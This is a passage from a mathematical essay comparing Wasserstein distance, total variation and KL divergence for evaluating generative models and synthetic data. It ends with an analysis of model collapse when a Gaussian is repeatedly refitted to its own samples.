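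Within a shrinking Gaussian, the tails account for much of the distance. The map moves each point in proportion to how far it is from the mean, so the squared cost at $z$ standard deviations is proportional to $z^2$. The outermost 5% of the mass (beyond 1.96 standard deviations) contributes

$$2\int_{1.96}^{\infty} z^2 \varphi(z)\,dz \approx 0.28,$$

or 28% of $W_2^2$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The middle half of the mass contributes only 7%. Under $W_1$, where the cost grows with $z$ instead of $z^2$, the share of the outermost 5% is 15%. These shares are the same whether the model has lost a tenth of its spread or all of it.

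A model can also lose only the tail, which adds very little to the Wasserstein distance. To illustrate this with the four faulty models of adult height from the beginning, we assume that real heights are Gaussian with mean 170 cm and standard deviation 10 cm.

| Fault | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 5 cm too high | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 0.20 |
| Half the spread | 4.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 0.32 |
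| Everyone over 2 m becomes exactly 2 m | 0.004 cm | 0.14 cm | 0.001 |
| One person in 1,000 is 3 m tall | 0.13 cm | 3.1 cm | 0.001 |

The shift and the halved spread have the same $W_2$, but the shift has a larger $W_1$. The missing tall people add little to either distance because they are few and close to the 2-metre limit. The giants are even fewer, but they are about a metre taller than the tallest real people, and squaring this gap makes them add a lot to $W_2$.

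### Why total variation is different

Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any one event, is almost the same for the last two models. Chewi and colleagues explain total variation as a transport problem in which every move counts as 1, whatever its length. If the giants were 30 metres tall instead of 3, $W_2$ would rise from 3.1 cm to 88 cm, but total variation would stay at 0.001.

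Total variation can also exaggerate tiny changes. Rounding every height to the nearest millimetre changes each one by at most half a millimetre, so $W_1$ and $W_2$ are at most 0.05 cm. But total variation is 1, its maximum, because rounded heights are always whole millimetres and exact heights almost never are.

If the data stay within a limited range, a small total variation guarantees a small $W_1$. When no two points are more than $D$ apart, $W_1$ is at most $D$ times the total variation, because only the mismatched mass has to move and none of it moves further than $D$. For example, if all heights lie between 50 and 250 cm and the total variation is 0.01, then $W_1$ is at most 2 cm.

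### Distance between what?

To compute the Wasserstein distance, we first need to choose a way to measure how far apart two data points are, called the ground distance. This is obvious for heights, but if each data point has both a height and a weight, we must choose how many kilograms count as much as one centimetre. If we then measure height in metres instead of centimetres without adjusting for the change, errors in height add almost nothing to the total. If two models can each produce only one output, the Wasserstein distance between them is the ground distance between those outputs, so it can't be more sensible than the ground distance.

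One way to compare pictures is pixel by pixel, but this often conflicts with what people see. If a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a viewer, but every pixel has changed from black to white or from white to black. A plain grey square differs from the original by only half as much at each pixel, so its pixel distance from the original is half that of the shifted checkerboard. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) conjectures that pixelwise distance is fundamentally unsuited to generating images.

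Most researchers therefore compare features, which are numbers that a trained neural network computes from a picture. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features of picture $x$, the ground distance is

$$d(x, x') = \lVert\phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert.$$

*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) tested both options. In pixel space, the Wasserstein distance failed to rise when it should have. With features from a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection, it gave meaningful results, and different networks led to very similar conclusions. This agreement is reassuring, but networks trained on the same photos may well ignore the same things. If $\phi$ ignores some aspect of a picture, a model can drift by any amount in that aspect while the distance stays at zero.

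Text has no pixels to compare, so the distance between words has to be chosen. If any two different words are at distance 1, $W_1$ equals total variation. Text embeddings give distances that reflect meaning, because they are lists of numbers that a network assigns to words or passages so that similar meanings lie close together. In the toy language, suppose that the embedding of "axolotl" lies 0.3 from "cat" and 1 from "the", and that a model drops "axolotl", which had probability 0.01. $W_1$ is 0.003 if the model gives that probability to "cat" and 0.01 if it gives it to "the", while total variation is 0.01 in both cases.

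The ground space can describe how a model learns examples instead of what they contain. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) represents each training example by its confidence, variability and correctness, three scores that record how a model learned it. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between synthetic and human-written datasets in this space. Two texts on unrelated subjects occupy the same point if their scores match, so a small distance means that the datasets behave similarly in training, though their content may differ.

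Even when the data points are fixed, Wasserstein distance depends on how the distance between them is measured. *How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) deals with data on curved spaces, such as the surface of a globe. It computes $W_1$ with distances along the surface, with straight lines through the surrounding space, and with distances on a flat map. On a globe of radius 1, opposite poles are 3.14 apart along the surface but only 2 apart in a straight line through the center. To compare these options, the paper adds noise to real data and checks whether each metric rises by more than its usual variation between samples.

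## When do the two measures disagree?

Wasserstein distance is the cost of moving mass and population risk is an average of losses, so it isn't obvious that either says anything about the other. The connection comes from a second formula for $W_1$, which contains no transport plan:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \max_h \left(\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h]\right), \qquad |h(x) - h(y)| \le \lVert x - y\rVert \text{ for all } x, y.$$

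The functions $h$ that satisfy this condition are 1-Lipschitz: their value changes by at most 1 when the input moves by 1. The formula is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, and half of it takes one line to prove. For any such $h$ and any transport plan $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \mathbb{E}_\gamma[h(X) - h(Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_\gamma\lVert X - Y\rVert,$$

so the gap between two averages never exceeds the cost of a plan. The harder half is that some $h$ closes the gap completely, which Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, prove.

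The earlier histogram, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on −1, 0 and 1, is at a $W_1$ distance of 0.4 from the model that puts all its probability on 0. The function $h(x) = |x|$ averages 0.4 on the real data and 0 on the model, so the difference between its averages equals the $W_1$ distance.

Statisticians call any distance of this form, the largest gap in averages over some class of functions, an "integral probability metric". If the class contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the distance is total variation. KL divergence belongs to another family, the f-divergences, which depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities at each point, not on how far apart the points are. According to results cited in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020), total variation is the only distance in both families, so no choice of functions $h$ will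 produce KL divergence.

### One predictor, two test sets

Now let $h$ be a loss. Fix a predictor $f$ and suppose that its loss changes by at most $L$ when a data point moves by 1. Dividing the loss by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and the duality gives

$$|R_P(f) - R_Q(f)| \le L\, W_1(P,Q).$$

With $L = 2$ and $W_1 = 0.05$, a predictor with a risk of 0.30 on synthetic data has a risk between 0.20 and 0.40 on real data. *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein, 2026) proves a version of this bound for classifiers. If a share $1-\alpha$ of the data is synthetic and the classes keep their real proportions, the gap is at most $(1-\alpha)L$ times the average of the $W_1$ distances within each class.

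This bounds the gap in risk between two test sets for the same predictor. It does not bound the risk of a model retrained on synthetic data, because retraining changes $f$ and therefore $L$. Suppose half the real examples lie at $x = -0.01$ with label 0 and half at $x = 0.01$ with label 1, and a generator shifts them all to the right by 0.02, so $W_1$ is only 0.02. A model trained on the synthetic examples might learn a ramp that is 0 up to $x = 0.01$ and climbs to 1 at $x = 0.03$. Its average absolute error is 0 on the synthetic data but 0.5 on the real data, because it predicts 0 for every real example. The bound still holds, but it only limits the gap to at most 1 because the ramp has slope 50.

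A bound for the retrained model needs a further assumption. One option is to require the same $L$ for every model that training could produce. If $f_Q$ has the lowest risk on $Q$ and $f_P$ the lowest on $P$, then

$$R_P(f_Q) \le R_Q(f_Q) + L W_1 \le R_Q(f_P) + L W_1 \le R_P(f_P) + 2 L W_1.$$

The Wasserstein term has a factor of 2 because the proof switches between the two distributions twice. Abeykoon and colleagues state a finite-sample theorem of this kind with only one Wasserstein term, but their proof also switches twice, so that term should be doubled.

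Qi, Dai and Zhu (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data*, put the assumption on the training procedure instead. When one of $m$ training examples moves by a distance $d$, the real risk of the resulting model may change by at most $L d / m^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Now pair $m$ synthetic examples with $m$ real ones along the best transport plan. Together they move a distance of $m W_1$ on average, so the expected risk after training on the synthetic examples differs from the expected risk after training on the real ones by at most

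$$L\, m^{1-\kappa}\, W_1.$$

This penalty doesn't depend on the number of synthetic examples when $\kappa = 1$, but grows in proportion to that number when $\kappa = 0$. The bound also limits how much better synthetic data can be than the same amount of real data.

In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) use $W_2$ to study models that minimise a weighted mix of the losses on real and synthetic data. In their bound, the Wasserstein term is proportional to the weight on synthetic data, and the term for the scarcity of real data is proportional to the weight on real data. The best mix usually includes both, but it is entirely synthetic if $W_2 = 0$. The theorem requires smooth, strongly convex losses and Lipschitz predictors, and it applies only if $W_2$ is small.

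All of these are upper limits, so a smaller distance lowers the limit but need not lower the risk. Abeykoon and colleagues compared two generators on credit card default data. The average $W_1$ distance for the minority class was 27,408 for one and 3,715 for the other. These distances are presumably so large because the features include sums of money. Classifiers trained with equal amounts of synthetic data from each generator had almost the same macro-F1 (an accuracy score that weights all classes equally), at 0.675 and 0.674. On forest cover data, the generator with the smaller distance had the lower macro-F1 in every setting. The differences between generators were not statistically significant, but with only three random seeds they could not have been, because the smallest two-sided p-value the test can produce from three pairs is 0.25.

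### Log loss usually falls outside the bound

The log loss of the model $N(0,1)$ at a point $x$ is $x^2/2$ plus a constant. Its slope grows with $|x|$, so no single $L$ bounds it. Suppose 1% of the test data moves a distance $D$ to the right. $W_1$ is then $0.01D$, but the average loss rises by $0.005D^2$. Increasing $D$ from 10 to 100 raises $W_1$ from 0.1 to 1 and the increase in loss from 0.5 to 50. Squared error also has an unbounded slope, except when the data and predictions are bounded.

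Qi and colleagues give conditions under which the bound applies to cross-entropy, the log loss of a classifier. The classifier must keep every probability between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, and its output must be Lipschitz in the input. With $\eta = 0.01$, the loss never exceeds 4.6 nats and its slope is at most 100 times the classifier's, so the bound may be very loose.

### Regression: move only the output

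For regression there is a more direct link, and it involves the excess risk itself instead of a gap between test sets. Real data are pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = m(x) + \varepsilon$. Let a model generate pairs $(x, f(x) + \varepsilon)$, with the same distribution of inputs and the same noise at each input. One way to turn the real pairs into the model's pairs is to keep each $x$ and its $\varepsilon$ fixed and move only the output, from $m(x) + \varepsilon$ to $f(x) + \varepsilon$. The cost of this plan is

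$$\mathbb{E}(m(x) - f(x))^2,$$

which is the excess risk under squared loss. Since $W_2^2$ is the lowest cost of any plan,

$$W_2^2(P,Q) \le \text{excess risk}.$$

We derived this ourselves, but the general result behind it is published. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, study transport plans that must leave a given part of the data, such as the input, unchanged. They prove that the least cost of such a plan is the average, over inputs, of the squared $W_2$ distance between the two output distributions at that input. In our regression, those two distributions are copies of each other shifted by $|m(x) - f(x)|$, so the excess risk equals the least cost of a plan that leaves the input unchanged.

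The Wasserstein distance can be much smaller when transport is allowed to move the inputs as well as the outputs. Suppose $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and $m(x)$ alternates between 0 and 1 across 200 cells of width 0.01. A model that always predicts the other value has an excess risk of 1. But swapping each cell with its neighbour makes all the outputs match and moves each input by only 0.01, so $W_2^2$ is at most 0.0001.

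KL divergence does not have this problem. Chemseddine and colleagues note that the KL divergence between the joint distributions always equals the average KL divergence between the conditional ones. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, both equal the excess risk divided by $2\sigma^2$.

The distance must at least include the inputs. Suppose the truth is $y = x$ and the model predicts $y = -x$, again with $x$ uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and without noise. The outputs are uniform on $[-1, 1]$ in both cases, so the distance between the output distributions is 0. The excess risk is

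$$\mathbb{E}(2x)^2 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

The distance between input–output pairs reflects the full error. The squared distance from a real pair $(x, x)$ to a model pair $(x', -x')$ is $(x - x')^2 + (x + x')^2 = 2x^2 + 2x'^2$, which averages $4/3$ under every transport plan. FID computed on pictures without their captions compares only outputs. If a generator drew perfect cats when users asked for dogs and perfect dogs when they asked for cats, its FID could be zero as long as the two requests were equally common.

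### Five ways to drift from a Gaussian

For models that take no input, no such plan links the two measures, and under log loss the measures can rank models in opposite orders. In the table, the real distribution is $P = N(0,1)$, and the excess risk of a model with distribution $Q$ is $KL(P\|Q)$. We calculated the values ourselves.

| Model $Q$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $KL(P\|Q)$, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
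| Shifted: $N(0.5, 1)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Half the spread: $N(0, 0.5^2)$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.807 |
| 1.5 times the spread: $N(0, 1.5^2)$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.128 |
| Outer 1% cut off, the rest scaled up | 0.021 | 0.06 | infinite |
| 1% spurious mass: a copy of $P$ shifted by 10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | at most 0.0101 |

The first three models are equally far from $P$ in $W_2$, but the model that has lost half its spread has more than six times the KL divergence of either of the other two. This matters for synthetic data because models typically lose spread when each generation trains only on the previous one's output.

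In the last two rows, the model without tails is the best of the five by $W_2$ and the worst by KL divergence, while the model with spurious mass is the reverse. Without tails, the missing mass only has to move a short distance, but 1% of real data falls where the model gives probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. The model with spurious mass still gives every real point at least 0.99 times its true density, so its log loss can rise by at most $-\log 0.99 = 0.0101$ nats, wherever the other 1% of its mass lies.

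*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) makes the point with a much worse model, using an argument from van den Oord and Dambre. The model samples from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs noise the other 99%. Its log loss is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ nats per picture higher than the excellent model's. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the log losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a model that outputs noise 99% of the time could still have a lower log loss than most others.

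The disagreement depends largely on the direction of the KL divergence. $KL(Q\|P)$, which averages over the model's output instead of the real data, is 0.01 for the model without tails and 0.44 for the one with spurious mass, so it ranks the two models the same way $W_2$ does. But $KL(Q\|P)$ is not an excess risk, and computing it requires the real density at every point the model produces, which nobody knows outside toy examples.

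### When a low excess risk guarantees a small distance

If all data lie within a bounded region, a small KL divergence does force a small Wasserstein distance. Pinsker's inequality states that the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. If no two points are more than $D$ apart, combining this with the earlier bound on $W_1$ by total variation gives

$$W_1(P,Q) \le D\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|Q)}.$$

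Gibbs and Su (2002) list both inequalities, and many similar ones, in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. For heights between 50 and 250 cm, an excess risk of 0.0002 nats guarantees that $W_1$ is at most 2 cm. The guarantee for $W_2$ is weaker. An inequality that Panaretos and Zemel list implies $W_2^2 \le D\, W_1$, which gives $W_2 \le 20$ cm here, since $D = 200$ cm.

Pinsker's inequality quickly becomes useless as texts get longer, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess risk of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 2 nats over 100 tokens. The inequality then bounds total variation by 1, which is already its maximum.

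Without a limit on the range of the data, the guarantee fails. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of a distribution with probability $1 - 1/n$ on 0 and $1/n$ on $n$. If the model has this distribution and all real data equal 0, the excess risk is $-\log(1 - 1/n)$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, but $W_1$ is always $n \times 1/n = 1$.

Talagrand's inequality replaces the limit on the range with a condition on the model's shape. If $Q$ is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then for every $P$ whatsoever,

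$$W_2^2(P,Q) \le 2\sigma^2\, KL(P\|Q).$$

In one dimension, the proof that Gozlan and Léonard present also shows exactly where the two measures part ways. Choose units in which $Q = N(0,1)$, with density $q$, and let $T$ be the map that moves $Q$ to $P$ by matching ranks. Conservation of mass requires $p(T(x))\,T'(x) = q(x)$, where $p$ is the density of $P$. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

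$$KL(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(T^2 - x^2) - \log T'\right].$$

Write $T^2 - x^2$ as $(T - x)^2 + 2x(T - x)$. Integration by parts turns the average of $x(T - x)$ into the average of $T' - 1$, so

$$KL(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}W_2^2(P,Q) + \mathbb{E}_Q\left[T' - 1 - \log T'\right].$$

The last term is never negative, which proves the inequality. It is zero only if $T' = 1$ everywhere, meaning the real data are a shifted copy of the model's data.

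This identity accounts for the first three rows of the table. The shifted model has $T' = 1$, so its KL divergence is half of $0.5^2$, or 0.125. For the model with half the spread, a $W_2$ of 0.5 is one full standard deviation of the model, and the real data are twice as spread out, so $T' = 2$. The sum is $0.5 + 0.307 = 0.807$. For the model with 1.5 times the spread, the same $W_2$ is only a third of the model's standard deviation and $T' = 2/3$, which gives $0.056 + 0.072 = 0.128$. KL divergence in effect measures distance relative to the model's own spread, which shrinks as the model collapses.

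When the excess risk is $KL(P\|Q)$, the condition in Talagrand's inequality applies to the model $Q$, so it isn't enough for the real data $P$ to be Gaussian. In the row with spurious mass, $P$ is a standard Gaussian but $Q$ is a mixture, and the inequality fails. There $W_2^2$ is 0.55, about 27 times as large as $2\,KL(P\|Q)$. The inequality holds if we swap $P$ and $Q$, because the Gaussian is then the second argument of the divergence. $2\,KL(Q\|P)$ is 0.89, which is larger than $W_2^2$.

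The constant does not depend on the dimension, whereas the $D$ in the bound from Pinsker's inequality is $\sqrt{d}$ for a unit cube in $d$ dimensions. Some non-Gaussian models also satisfy a Talagrand inequality, with a different constant. *A variational approach to some transport inequalities* (2015) recounts that Otto and Villani proved that if $Q$ satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, it also satisfies a Talagrand inequality. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality bounds the KL divergence from $Q$ in terms of how steeply the ratio of the two densities varies.

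A weaker condition is enough to bound $W_1$. Bobkov and Götze showed that $W_1$ is at most a constant times the square root of $KL(P\|Q)$, for every $P$, exactly when all 1-Lipschitz functions have tails under $Q$ at least as light as a Gaussian's, a condition that heavy-tailed models don't meet. *Optimal Bounds* states this condition in terms of moment-generating functions.

Many generators feed Gaussian noise through a neural network $G$, and for these the constant depends on how steep $G$ is. If $G$ moves two outputs at most $K$ times as far apart as the noise that produced them, then

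$$W_2^2(P,Q) \le 2K^2\, KL(P\|Q).$$

The proof reweights the noise so that $G$ turns it into $P$ instead of $Q$, which can be done without changing the KL divergence. It then applies Talagrand's inequality to the noise and uses the fact that $G$ stretches the transport plan by a factor of at most $K$. A network that sends 1% of its output to a distant, separate cluster must be very steep somewhere, so $K$ is large and the guarantee is weak for the kind of model in the table's last row.

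### A small distance does not guarantee a low excess risk

Even on a bounded domain, a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small excess risk. Cutting off the outer 0.0001% of a Gaussian instead of the outer 1% brings both Wasserstein distances closer to zero, but the excess risk is still infinite.

The problem is not limited to zero probabilities. Another example from *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* has the density $1 + \sin(2\pi n x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, a fine ripple around the uniform distribution. Suppose the real data have this density and the model is uniform. By our calculation, $W_1$ is $1/(2\pi n)$, because mass only has to move from each crest to the next trough. The excess risk is $1 - \log 2 \approx 0.31$ nats for every $n$. With 100 ripples, $W_1$ is about 0.0016, although the model captures none of the ripple.

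High-dimensional data provide a more practical example. Suppose a model reproduces a random curve perfectly but makes every curve 0.1% too large. The curve has $n$ independent Gaussian coordinates, whose variances sum to at most $S$, however large $n$ is. Each coordinate adds about $0.001^2$ to the KL divergence, whatever its variance, for a total of about $n/1{,}000{,}000$ nats. The total passes 1 nat at about a million coordinates and is infinite for a true curve, which has infinitely many. $W_2$ never exceeds $0.001\sqrt{S}$. Qi and colleagues use the same comparison to show that total variation equals 1 for curves whose scale is even slightly wrong, which is why they measure a generator's error by $W_1$.

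There are two ways to recover a guarantee. One is to work with a finite set of outcomes and forbid very small probabilities. If distinct outcomes are at least $d_{\min}$ apart, Gibbs and Su show that total variation is at most $W_1/d_{\min}$. Suppose also that the model gives every outcome a probability of at least $q_{\min}$. Combining their result with their bound on KL divergence by the chi-squared distance, $\sum (p - q)^2/q$, we get

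$$KL(P\|Q) \le \frac{2\,W_1^2}{q_{\min}\, d_{\min}^2}.$$

Suppose the words in the toy language are at least 0.3 apart, and the model gives "axolotl" a probability of 0.007 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to "cat", 0.3 away. Then $W_1$ is 0.0009, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.0026 nats on the excess risk, whose true value is 0.0006. As the model's probability for "axolotl" approaches zero, this upper bound grows to infinity, so the formula no longer guarantees a small excess risk when a rare word is close to vanishing.

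The other way is to blur both distributions. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to the real data and to the model's output. Two points a distance $r$ apart become two Gaussians whose KL divergence is $r^2/2s^2$. Averaging this over the best transport plan, and using the fact that mixing never increases KL divergence, we find that the blurred distributions satisfy

$$KL(P_s\|Q_s) \le \frac{W_2^2(P,Q)}{2s^2}.$$

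Panaretos and Zemel mention a similar result for total variation and $W_1$. For the Gaussian without its outer 1%, adding noise with $s = 0.1$ reduces the KL divergence from infinity to at most 0.18 nats.

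## What happens when a Gaussian is refitted to its own samples?

Refitting a Gaussian under replacement is about the simplest training loop in which a model can lose spread. Let the real distribution $P$ be $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$. Each generation draws $n$ samples from the previous model and uses the Gaussian with their mean and variance as the new model, $Q_t = N(\mu_t, \sigma_t^2)$. We can calculate both measures of drift exactly for this loop, and they lead to very different conclusions about it.

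### One refit, then many

The average of $n$ draws from $Q_t$ misses $\mu_t$ by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$. The sample variance, with the usual divisor $n-1$, equals $\sigma_t^2$ times a random factor $S$ that averages 1. So

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt n} Z_{t+1}, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2\, S_{t+1},$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $(n-1)S$ has a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For Gaussian samples, $Z$ and $S$ are independent of each other and of everything that came before. With $n = 100$, the mean typically moves by a tenth of the current standard deviation, and the variance typically changes by up to 14% in either direction.

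Start from the real distribution and apply the two rules $t$ times:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma^2 S_1 S_2 \cdots S_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\left(Z_1 + \sqrt{S_1}\,Z_2 + \dots + \sqrt{S_1 \cdots S_{t-1}}\,Z_t\right).$$

In their 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues describe repeated refitting as a random walk of the model's parameters. The walk is unusual because each step of the mean is proportional to the current spread, and each refit multiplies the spread by a random factor. If the spread shrinks, later steps of the mean shrink with it.

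### The average squared distance

The steps of the mean are uncorrelated. Since every $S$ averages 1, the average of $\sigma_t^2$ over runs is $\sigma^2$ at every generation, and each step adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mu_t - \mu)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 t}{n}.$$

The other part of $W_2^2$ between Gaussians is $(\sigma_t - \sigma)^2$, which involves the standard deviation. Let $c$ be the average of $\sqrt S$, the expected ratio of the sample standard deviation to the true one:

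$$c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{4n}.$$

It is slightly less than 1, because the square root of a fluctuating quantity averages less than the square root of its average. For $n = 100$ it is 0.9975. The average of $\sigma_t$ is then $\sigma c^t$, and expanding the square gives $\mathbb{E}(\sigma_t - \sigma)^2 = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2 c^t$. Altogether,

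$$\mathbb{E}[W_2^2(P, Q_t)] = \frac{\sigma^2 t}{n} + 2\sigma^2(1 - c^t).$$

While $t$ is much smaller than $n$, the spread term is about $\sigma^2 t/(2n)$ and the total is about $1.5\,\sigma^2 t/n$. Shumailov and colleagues obtained this first-order result in the preprint by expanding in powers of $1/n$. For $n = 100$, it gives $1.5\sigma^2$ after 100 generations, close to the exact $1.45\sigma^2$. After 1,000 generations it gives $15\sigma^2$, while the exact value is $11.8\sigma^2$, because the spread term can't exceed $2\sigma^2$ even as the mean term keeps growing.

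The factor of 1.5 applies only in one dimension. With $d$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, each generation initially adds $d\sigma^2/n$ through the mean and, by our calculation, about $d(d+1)\sigma^2/4n$ through the covariance, because there are many more covariances than means to estimate. In 100 dimensions, the covariance contribution is therefore about 25 times the mean's at first, and the mean's catches up only much later.

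### Theorem 3.1

The best-known theorem about model collapse concerns this loop. Theorem 3.1 of the *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues allows any original distribution $\mathcal D_0$, in any number of dimensions, provided the first sample has some variance. Every later generation fits a Gaussian using the unbiased mean and covariance and a fixed sample size. Then, as $t \to \infty$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2(Q_t, \mathcal D_0)\right] \to \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Sigma_t \to 0 \text{ with probability 1.}$$

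The supplement to the paper proves the first half by ignoring the covariance. Let $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\Sigma_0$ be the mean and covariance of the original sample. The triangle inequality, together with $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, gives

$$W_2^2(Q_t, \mathcal D_0) \ge \tfrac12\lVert \mu_t - \hat\mu_0\rVert^2 - W_2^2\left(\mathcal D_0, N(\hat\mu_0, \hat\Sigma_0)\right).$$

The last term is a constant, the error from replacing the original data with a Gaussian. The first term increases on average by $\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma_0/2n$ per generation, so the expected value grows without bound.

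The first half of the theorem is about an average over runs, and the second is about what happens within almost every run.

### What a single run does

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. A martingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1 if its expected absolute value stays below a fixed bound (Doob's convergence theorem).

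The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is a nonnegative martingale with mean $\sigma^2$ in every generation, so it converges. If its limit were positive, the ratio of successive variances would have to approach 1. But that ratio is a fresh draw of $S$ in every generation, and for $n = 100$ it differs from 1 by more than 10% about half the time, so the limit must be zero. The supplement's proof of the second half of Theorem 3.1 uses the same argument.

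The mean $\mu_t$ is also a martingale, and its average squared error grows without limit. But Doob's theorem asks only about its average absolute size. The average length of a step is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma c^t/\sqrt n$, which shrinks geometrically, so the average total distance that the mean travels, over infinitely many generations, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n\,(1-c)} \approx 3.2\,\sigma\sqrt n.$$

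For $n = 100$ that is about $32\sigma$. It's a crude bound, since most of this travel is back and forth, but it is finite, and so the mean settles at some value $\mu_\infty$. In almost every run, therefore,

$$W_2^2(P, Q_t) \to (\mu_\infty - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The model collapses to a single point a finite distance from the real mean. Suresh and colleagues argue that the mean converges because its steps shrink to zero. That alone is not enough, since a random walk with independent steps of typical size $1/\sqrt k$ never converges, even though its steps also shrink to zero. The mean's steps shrink exponentially, which is fast enough for it to converge. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2026), proves that the mean, the covariance and the Wasserstein distance all converge to finite random limits in almost every run.

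The result doesn't depend on Gaussians either. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) uses martingales to show that a purely generative loop, in which each round's data are used to generate the next, ends with all its probability on a single random point.

### How far away does a run end?

None of these theorems gives the distribution of $\mu_\infty$, but for large $n$ we can work it out. Suppose someone tells us all the factors $S_1, S_2, \dots$ in a run. Given these, $\mu_\infty$ is a sum of independent Gaussian steps, with variance

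$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + S_1 + S_1 S_2 + S_1 S_2 S_3 + \dots\right).$$

When $n$ is large, this sum is close to an integral whose distribution Daniel Dufresne found in 1990 in a study of pension funding. It comes out as $\sigma^2$ divided by a standard exponential variable. A Gaussian whose variance is random in this way follows Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which gives

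$$\Pr\left(|\mu_\infty - \mu| \le x\sigma\right) \approx \frac{x}{\sqrt{2 + x^2}}.$$

Half of all runs end within $0.82\sigma$ of the real mean, about 10% end more than $3\sigma$ away, and about 1% more than $10\sigma$. In the median run, $W_2^2$ tends to about $1.67\sigma^2$, of which $\sigma^2$ comes from the lost spread.

The sample size has dropped out of the formula. A larger $n$ makes each step smaller, but it also slows the collapse that eventually stops the walk, and the two effects cancel. What $n$ controls is the speed. In a typical run the variance falls roughly as $e^{-t/n}$, so with 100 samples it halves about every 70 generations, and with a million samples about every 700,000. (A chain of ten generations with a million samples each has an expected $W_2^2$ of only $0.000015\sigma^2$.)

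### The runs that carry the average

Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so the average of $W_2^2$ can diverge even though $W_2^2$ itself settles in almost every run. With $n = 100$, the average after 1,000 generations is $11.8\sigma^2$, but fewer than one run in ten has a value that large.

The variance is even more skewed across runs. At generation 1,000, the median run has a variance of about $0.00004\sigma^2$, and only about 1.2% of runs still have as much variance as the real data. Yet the average over runs is exactly $\sigma^2$, and by our estimate half of that average comes from about four runs in a million, each with a variance of more than $20{,}000\sigma^2$. The mean also takes very large steps in these runs. The average distance therefore diverges because of a few runs with far too much spread, even though the typical model has almost no spread.

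Pooling the output of many chains gives a similar illusion. Take one sample from the generation-$t$ model of each of a large number of independent runs. The variance of the pool is the average variance within runs plus the variance of the means between runs,

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 t}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{t}{n}\right).$$

Shumailov and colleagues derive this formula as an approximation, but it is exact when the estimates are unbiased. The pool gets wider with every generation even though nearly every chain in it narrows to a point. They use Wasserstein distance because the growing variance does not measure how far a given generation's estimates are from the original values.

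The divergence in the theorem also depends on using the expected squared distance. The average of $W_2$ stays bounded because the average absolute error of the mean does. For large $n$, the average of $W_2$ levels off at about $1.91\sigma$.

### Two readings of the theorem

Explaining Theorem 3.1 in the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues write that the approximation will "diverge arbitrarily far from the original one" and collapse to zero variance, with probability 1. If "with probability 1" covers both claims, as the sentence suggests, then the first is wrong for Wasserstein distance. The distance converges in almost every run, although the average of its square grows without bound. One can also defend the weaker claim that, for any given distance, some runs will end further away.

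Schaeffer and colleagues reexamine the same theorem to find out which of its two terms causes the divergence. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they split the expected $W_2^2$ into a term for the means, which they mark as tending to infinity, and a term for the covariances, which they mark as tending to 0:

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_t + \Sigma_0 - 2\left(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_0^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

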